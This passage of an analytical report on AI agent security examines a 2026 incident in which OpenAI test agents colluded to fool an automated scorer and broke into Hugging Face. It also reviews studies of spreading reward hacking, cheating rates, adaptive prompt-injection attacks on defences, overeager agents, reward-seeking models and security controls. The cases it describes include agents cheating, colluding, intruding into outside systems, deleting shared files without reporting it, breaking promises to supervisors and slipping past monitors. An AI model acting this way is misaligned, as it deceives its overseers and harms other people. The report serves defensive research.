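In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and about 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

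OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the agents involved had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents found a place to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They worked together mostly on fooling the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never built, as far as METR knows.

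The rogue agents entry fits the Hugging Face attack best, especially since it covers collusion. Unexpected code execution fits in part, because the registry's rule for it includes escapes from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. These entries correctly identify containment and monitoring as weak points. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

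Goal hijack fits poorly because no outsider planted the instructions that some agents gave others, and the agents that followed them were already looking for ways to cheat. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

The list doesn't capture the agents' motive. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR later read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they were mostly after information about the scorer. The incident would get the same code either way, but the response should differ. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI should protect the answers better. If they wanted to satisfy the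 scorer by any means, OpenAI should remove impossible tasks and look at what its training had rewarded.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. A code from the agentic list could help someone find similar cases in the log, but it couldn't replace the investigation.

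The lists only partly cover coordination between agents. The entry on insecure communication is about tampering with messages, but at OpenAI the main problem was that the agents could communicate at all. Encryption, one of the usual remedies for tampering, might have made the agents' plans harder to discover.

The cascading failures category isn't a good match either. The agents at OpenAI joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they weren't simply misled like the agents in OWASP's false-alarm example. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

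*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted did so. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were later given new problems and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

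Catching a cheat didn't help much, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A company that tested each agent separately could therefore get reassuring results and still end up with a team that cheats. The entry for rogue agents covers both a single misbehaving agent and a colluding group, so a company could work through it and test only for the single agent. Vaid's agents worked on tasks that offered a way to cheat, and the same rates may not apply to ordinary office work. But the experiments make it more plausible that contact between agents contributed to what happened at OpenAI.

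The break-in also shows that whether a failure counts as "without an attacker" depends on whose perspective one takes. It was such a failure for OpenAI, because nobody had tampered with its agents. Hugging Face, however, faced an intrusion from outside, and ordinary application security was relevant whatever the intruders were trying to achieve. A catalogue could reasonably record the event either way, and the choice would change the shares in the registry's table.

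METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information, although METR found no important omissions beyond those it notes. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. The conclusions about motive are probably sound because they rest on what many agents wrote as they worked, but the exact counts are less certain.

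### How often models cheat in tests

Tests of cheating provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

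Other models did far worse. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. No attacker was involved, and the incident closely resembles the law firm's deletion.

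The differences between the best models may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Its scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often agents would cheat in ordinary work.

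A model's resistance to attackers is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Attackers had a 2.3% chance of success against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon within 15 attempts. Yet Faisal reports that Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, many times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A law firm that chose its assistant by the injection results alone would be well protected against malicious instructions in a stranger's email, but could end up with a model more likely to cut corners with its files.

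In its own tests of older models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, though it hadn't prompted any of them to. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The rates over 475 runs per model included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

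AISI regards its rates as minimums because the AI model it uses to spot cheating can miss cases. AISI's tests all involved hacking, whereas Gray Swan's tasks are more ordinary, so the drop from AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to Gray Swan's 1.1% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, isn't evidence of progress.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Comparing a list with recorded incidents can only show whether it covers what has already gone wrong. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, from March 2026, instead starts with threats that might arise and checks how well 16 security frameworks cover them. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%. That score is for all of OWASP's work on agents, and the ten entries alone would presumably have scored lower.

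The researchers scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats in nine categories. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, which means that an agent may respond differently to the same request at different times. Their average score was 1.231 in that category and 1.340 in the next lowest, data leakage.

According to the abstract, no framework achieves "majority coverage" of any category, which seems to contradict OWASP's score of 65.3%. If that score were the share of threats OWASP covers, both couldn't be true, because a framework that covers less than half of every category can't cover more than half of the total.

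The numbers do fit together if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. OWASP's average would then be

0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96,

just below the average of 2 that the researchers set as the minimum they expected. If a score of 1 means no coverage, 2 is the halfway point, and OWASP is 48% of the way from nothing to full coverage. A framework that covered nothing would score 33%. So the 65.3% sounds considerably better than it is.

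Even on this reading, if all nine OWASP categories are below 2 and the overall average is 1.96, most of them must be only just below 2. Such similar results are possible, but a little surprising for subjects as different as prompt injection and approval screens.

The bigger weakness is that the threats came from a generative AI model. The researchers compiled a description of how companies build multi-agent systems and used the model to generate about 1,700 candidate threats from it. One certified specialist first reviewed these for plausibility, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant or out of scope.

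A model that has to find a threat in every component will find one, even if no one would ever encounter it. One of the 193 threats involves an attacker who submits a dangerous request on a Friday so that it goes through automatically before anyone reviews it on Monday. Others are near duplicates, such as two that describe tools running invisibly when a programmer accepts a suggestion. That problem could count twice for or against a framework. The scores also weight all threats equally, so a company can't use them to tell which framework would prevent the most harm.

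The nine categories don't include misalignment. They focus on threats that arise when agents work together, and most, such as injection and memory poisoning, are about attacks. OWASP's lead is therefore weak evidence that its work covers agents that misbehave on their own.

The low score for non-determinism is more useful because the problem is easy to see in the rebuilt Replit incident. Agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions, so a company that tried the task once had a roughly even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Across all the replications, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. At the lower rate, an agent would complete five test runs without the mistake about 37% of the time.

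## Which agent failures the recommended controls can stop

An agent can pass five test runs and delete a client's files on the sixth, so the law firm needs controls that work on failures it has never seen. OWASP recommends many such controls in its agentic list, and most fall into six groups: input filtering, narrow permissions, sandboxing, human approval, behaviour monitoring and shutdown. Each depends on an assumption about what causes a failure, and some of these assumptions hold only for attacks.

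### Six controls and two failures

Narrow permissions go together with a principle OWASP calls "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The older principle of least privilege limits what a program can access, while least agency also limits what an agent may decide by itself. According to the security vendor ThreatLocker, OWASP particularly wants companies to avoid autonomy where it adds no value. Suppose 3,000 of the law firm's 4,000 files have a client number in their names. An ordinary script could sort those, and it wouldn't delete some of them to meet a deadline. The firm would need the assistant only for the other 1,000.

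| Control | What it assumes | Against a hijacked agent | Against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Harm starts with hostile text that a filter can recognise | Stops familiar attacks, but persistent attackers often get through | Has nothing to catch |
| Narrow permissions and least agency | The agent can do its job without the most dangerous actions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage in the same way |
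| Sandboxing | The work can happen away from anything valuable | Contains harmful code, and prevents leaks if the sandbox has no outside connection | Protects the originals until somebody accepts the results |
| Human approval | The reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one | Works if the action looks out of place | Works for actions nobody asked for, less well if the reviewer relies on the agent's explanation |
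| Behaviour monitoring | Bad behaviour looks different from normal behaviour | Can detect a sudden change | Can miss a tendency that was there from the start |
| Shutdown | Somebody notices in time | Stops the attack, and the agent can return once the hostile text is gone | Stops the current task, but the tendency returns with the agent |

Input filtering could have helped the law firm only with the leak, but narrow permissions would have limited the damage from both the leak and the deletion. The firm could have let the assistant send attachments only to known contacts and delete files only by moving them to a recycling folder. The merger files would then have stayed inside the firm, and the solicitor could have restored the 1,500 deleted files. Both rules work whatever caused the failure, although staff would have to send the first attachment to each new client themselves.

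A sandbox is harder to judge because the assistant's job is to change real files. The firm could let it sort a copy of the shared drive, so that any deletions affect only the copy. But somebody eventually has to replace the original folders with the sorted ones. If nobody notices that the copy has gone from 4,000 files to 2,500, the firm loses the same files a few hours later.

How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer sees. Trent recommends requiring approval from a person or a policy before an agent writes, deletes, sends or pays. A solicitor who asked an AI assistant to sort files should be alarmed by a single request to delete 1,500 of them. If the assistant asked about each file separately, reviewing the requests at five seconds each would take more than two hours, and the solicitor would probably stop reading them. The assistant might also wrongly describe the files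 as duplicates. The reviewer would be better protected if the file system, rather than the assistant, listed the files and showed whether copies existed elsewhere.

For monitoring, Sotiropoulos suggests looking for drift, unexpected use of tools and new communication partners. The stranger's address would have been a new partner. The deletion is harder to detect this way, because an assistant that learned in training to clear a backlog by deleting files has not drifted, and a record of its "normal" behaviour would include the problem. *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a blog post by the vendor Zenity, warns that rogue agents can still appear "superficially compliant". A fixed rule, such as an alert after 50 deletions in an hour, would work better here because it doesn't depend on how the assistant behaved before.

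Even attacks can be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. In the sessions that King and colleagues recorded, the typical harmless session matched the typical malicious one on the operating-system measurements most useful for detection. The detectors separated harmless sessions from malicious ones by their extreme values. A firm that set its alarms to go off at anything unusual would therefore get many false alarms.

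A shutdown can come too late to prevent damage. Velida, who built the health-tracking app, can revoke his agent's access within seconds, but he first has to notice that something is wrong and run the command. An assistant that deletes ten files a second would delete all 1,500 in two and a half minutes. Sotiropoulos also recommends rate limits, which would give people time to react. At one deletion a minute, deleting the files would take 25 hours.

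### Attackers who adapt

Researchers used to test defences against prompt injection by replaying a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can reword a failed message and try again. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve popular defences with attacks that adapted in this way, and the attack success rate rose from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

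Several teams have since repeated the comparison with newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven models on 1,024 web tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each task. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a test of PIGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, which checks the agent's actions against permission rules rather than screening the text it reads.

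| What the researchers attacked | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve defences, 2025 | Nearly 0% | Over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on web tasks | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 on web tasks | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Five other models on web tasks | At most 4.00% | 78.81–95.41% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with an input filter | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| An agent with permission rules | 4.2% | 2.6% |

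The tests differ in their tasks and in how hard the attackers tried, so the rows don't show which defence is best. But the two columns show that a test with fixed attacks can mislead. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against fixed attacks, but once the attackers adapted, they succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often.

The input filter's 8.2% is partly due to DeepSeek's model, which was already fairly resistant. Fixed attacks on the model without the filter succeeded less often than adaptive attacks with it. The filter also blocked a lot of legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agent completed 89.5% of its tasks without the filter and only 54.4% with it, a drop large enough that a law firm would probably soon turn the filter off.

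Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a much more persistent attacker. Sixteen AI agents shared notes as they searched for text that would make a model do something unrelated to its task. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make the model record blood pressure readings. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and in 99 against each of three models with downloadable weights, including Kimi K3.

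The result also depended on which model ran the attack. Within 150 attempts, attackers using three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while attackers using Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios. A defence that works today may therefore fail against next year's attackers.

These figures may overstate the danger to a law firm. The researchers chose harmless actions to test whether a model ignores a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises harm. A model that records a false blood pressure might still refuse to send merger files to an unknown address. Google's protections outside the model were also off. With those protections on, a weaker attacker still succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios from a different test, using at most 25 attempts at each. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely only on hardening the model.

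Permission rules had more encouraging results. Without them, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat application and 19% of the time in a banking one. With them, the average across three applications fell to a few per cent, and adapting the attacks didn't help. This makes sense, since rewording an email doesn't change a rule against unknown recipients. But the study tried only one hand-written type of adaptive attack, and sixteen agents with 320 attempts might have succeeded more often. The researchers call the contrast with defences inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive". Progent can also use a language model to update its rules, which gives attackers another target.

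Restricting permissions also does not stop hijacks that only corrupt the agent's answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks with that aim succeeded in 40.57% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5. Attacks meant to make the agent change something in an application succeeded in 7.90% and 28.52% of cases, respectively. Even if the law firm's assistant could only read, a stranger's email could still put a false statement into the solicitor's morning summary.

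### Measurements without an attacker

Researchers have done much less to measure how these controls affect failures that involve no attacker. In May 2026, *Overeager Coding Agents* reported that no existing benchmark measured how often agents overstep on harmless tasks. The paper calls an agent "overeager" if, given a harmless request, it takes actions that are outside the request's scope and not needed to complete it. The term covers both error and misalignment because it describes what the agent did, not why.

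*SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in about one in five harmless tasks (19.51%), over 10,000 runs with different combinations of agent software and model. In one task, a routine data migration, all four combinations shown leaked credentials for live systems. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The rate also doesn't show how much any control would reduce the behaviour.

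The earlier study comes closest to testing human approval. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study ran four agent products about 7,500 times on 500 scenarios. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which have permissive designs, overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is consistent with approval helping, but the products differ in other ways too. A better experiment would test one product with approval switched on and off, and count how often people approved something they shouldn't have.

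The same study found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Clear instructions also seem to help against attackers. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully.

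These two results are good evidence for the part of least agency that takes almost no effort, which is telling the agent exactly what its job is. But an agent can ignore its instructions, as Replit's agent reportedly did, so withholding permissions is a more reliable control. Claude Code's perfect score may also be fragile, because *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task.

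The rebuilt Replit incident tested isolation directly, though on a small scale, and no agent wiped live data when the tests ran on a temporary database. Tests of monitoring, such as the one by King and colleagues, mostly involve attacks. Comparable figures for shutdown are even harder to find.

The evidence on these failures is thin, and much of the table's last column rests on reasoning about how the controls work. That reasoning is strong for permissions, because a file system that blocks deletion will also block it for a misaligned assistant. It is much weaker for approval and monitoring, which depend on what people notice.

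### What only the developer can change

The law firm decides what its assistant may do, but the assistant's tendencies come mostly from training, which the developer controls. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception and related risks in AI models, published an experiment on one such tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work, usually during training.

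Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model pursuing a good score behaves the same as one trying to help whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

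The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well.

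These versions had received no safety training and differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The rise also varied between tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the two sets of documents affected the models. Still, when they checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it identified the right authority each time in a test on short coding tasks. They also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

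The experiment gives a plausible explanation for something like the law firm's deletion. An assistant that had learned to satisfy graders might delete the files because it expected a score for an empty inbox, even though nobody at the firm was scoring it. The firm couldn't easily discover this because it sees only the finished product. A developer can compare versions from different stages of training, change what training rewards and examine activity inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the episodes sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

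Developers can't simply train the problem away. A reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test because it works out what the test rewards. Penalising the bad behaviour they find may teach the model more about what graders check without changing its underlying tendency. A deployer should therefore treat a good safety score as useful evidence about the model, but not as a reason to let it erase files.

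Developers' safety frameworks cover matters that deployers' lists leave out, chiefly whether a model is safe enough to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. It also lists deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide for builders and defenders, covers application design, access controls, protection while an agent is running, suppliers and testing.

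The cause of the law firm's deletion could go unexamined under both approaches. The deletion is far too small to reach a threshold meant for catastrophes, and the firm can follow OWASP's advice without learning why the assistant deletes things. A large client could press the developer to say how often the model oversteps on ordinary tasks, but a small law firm has little bargaining power and would have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

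### Conventional security as a response to misalignment

The best argument for treating misalignment as an ordinary security problem is that the firm doesn't need to understand the misalignment. Even developers struggle to measure a model's aims, but anyone can check in an afternoon whether an account can delete files. A bank requires two signatures on a large transfer without first finding out which employees are honest, and Sotiropoulos similarly advises companies to treat odd behaviour by agents like an insider threat.

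The same limits also protect against attackers and plain errors. ThreatLocker asks what an agent can still do once it is "manipulated, compromised, or simply wrong". Similarly, the Five Eyes agencies, in Trent's summary, want organisations to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. If the law firm can afford one improvement this year, restricting deletion is a much better purchase than investigating the assistant's aims.

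This argument is convincing for actions that the firm can forbid or undo, but less so for harm an agent can do with the permissions its job requires. Velida gave his agent twelve read-only tools, so it can't damage his health records, but it can still misinterpret his sleep data and give him bad advice. Suppose the law firm's assistant has to summarise 200 contracts by noon, reads 120 of them and writes as if it had read them all. It would have broken no access rule. An independent log of which files it opened would expose the shortcut, but not if the assistant had opened every contract and ignored the last 80.

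The comparison with dishonest employees also has a weakness, because a clerk's habits affect one bank, while thousands of companies may use the same model and inherit the same tendency. Each company would have to set the right limits on the model, and small firms are the least likely to manage it. Even a company with plenty of expertise can fail to contain its agents, as OpenAI did when its supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that found and corrected the tendency could help all the companies using the model at once.

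Limits also tend to loosen as agents become more useful. The firm may later want the assistant to manage its archive, including destroying old files when the law requires it. The firm could still insist on a waiting period, backups and a solicitor's approval for each batch. But it would have to restore the assistant's permission to delete files and rely more on its judgement about which ones to destroy.
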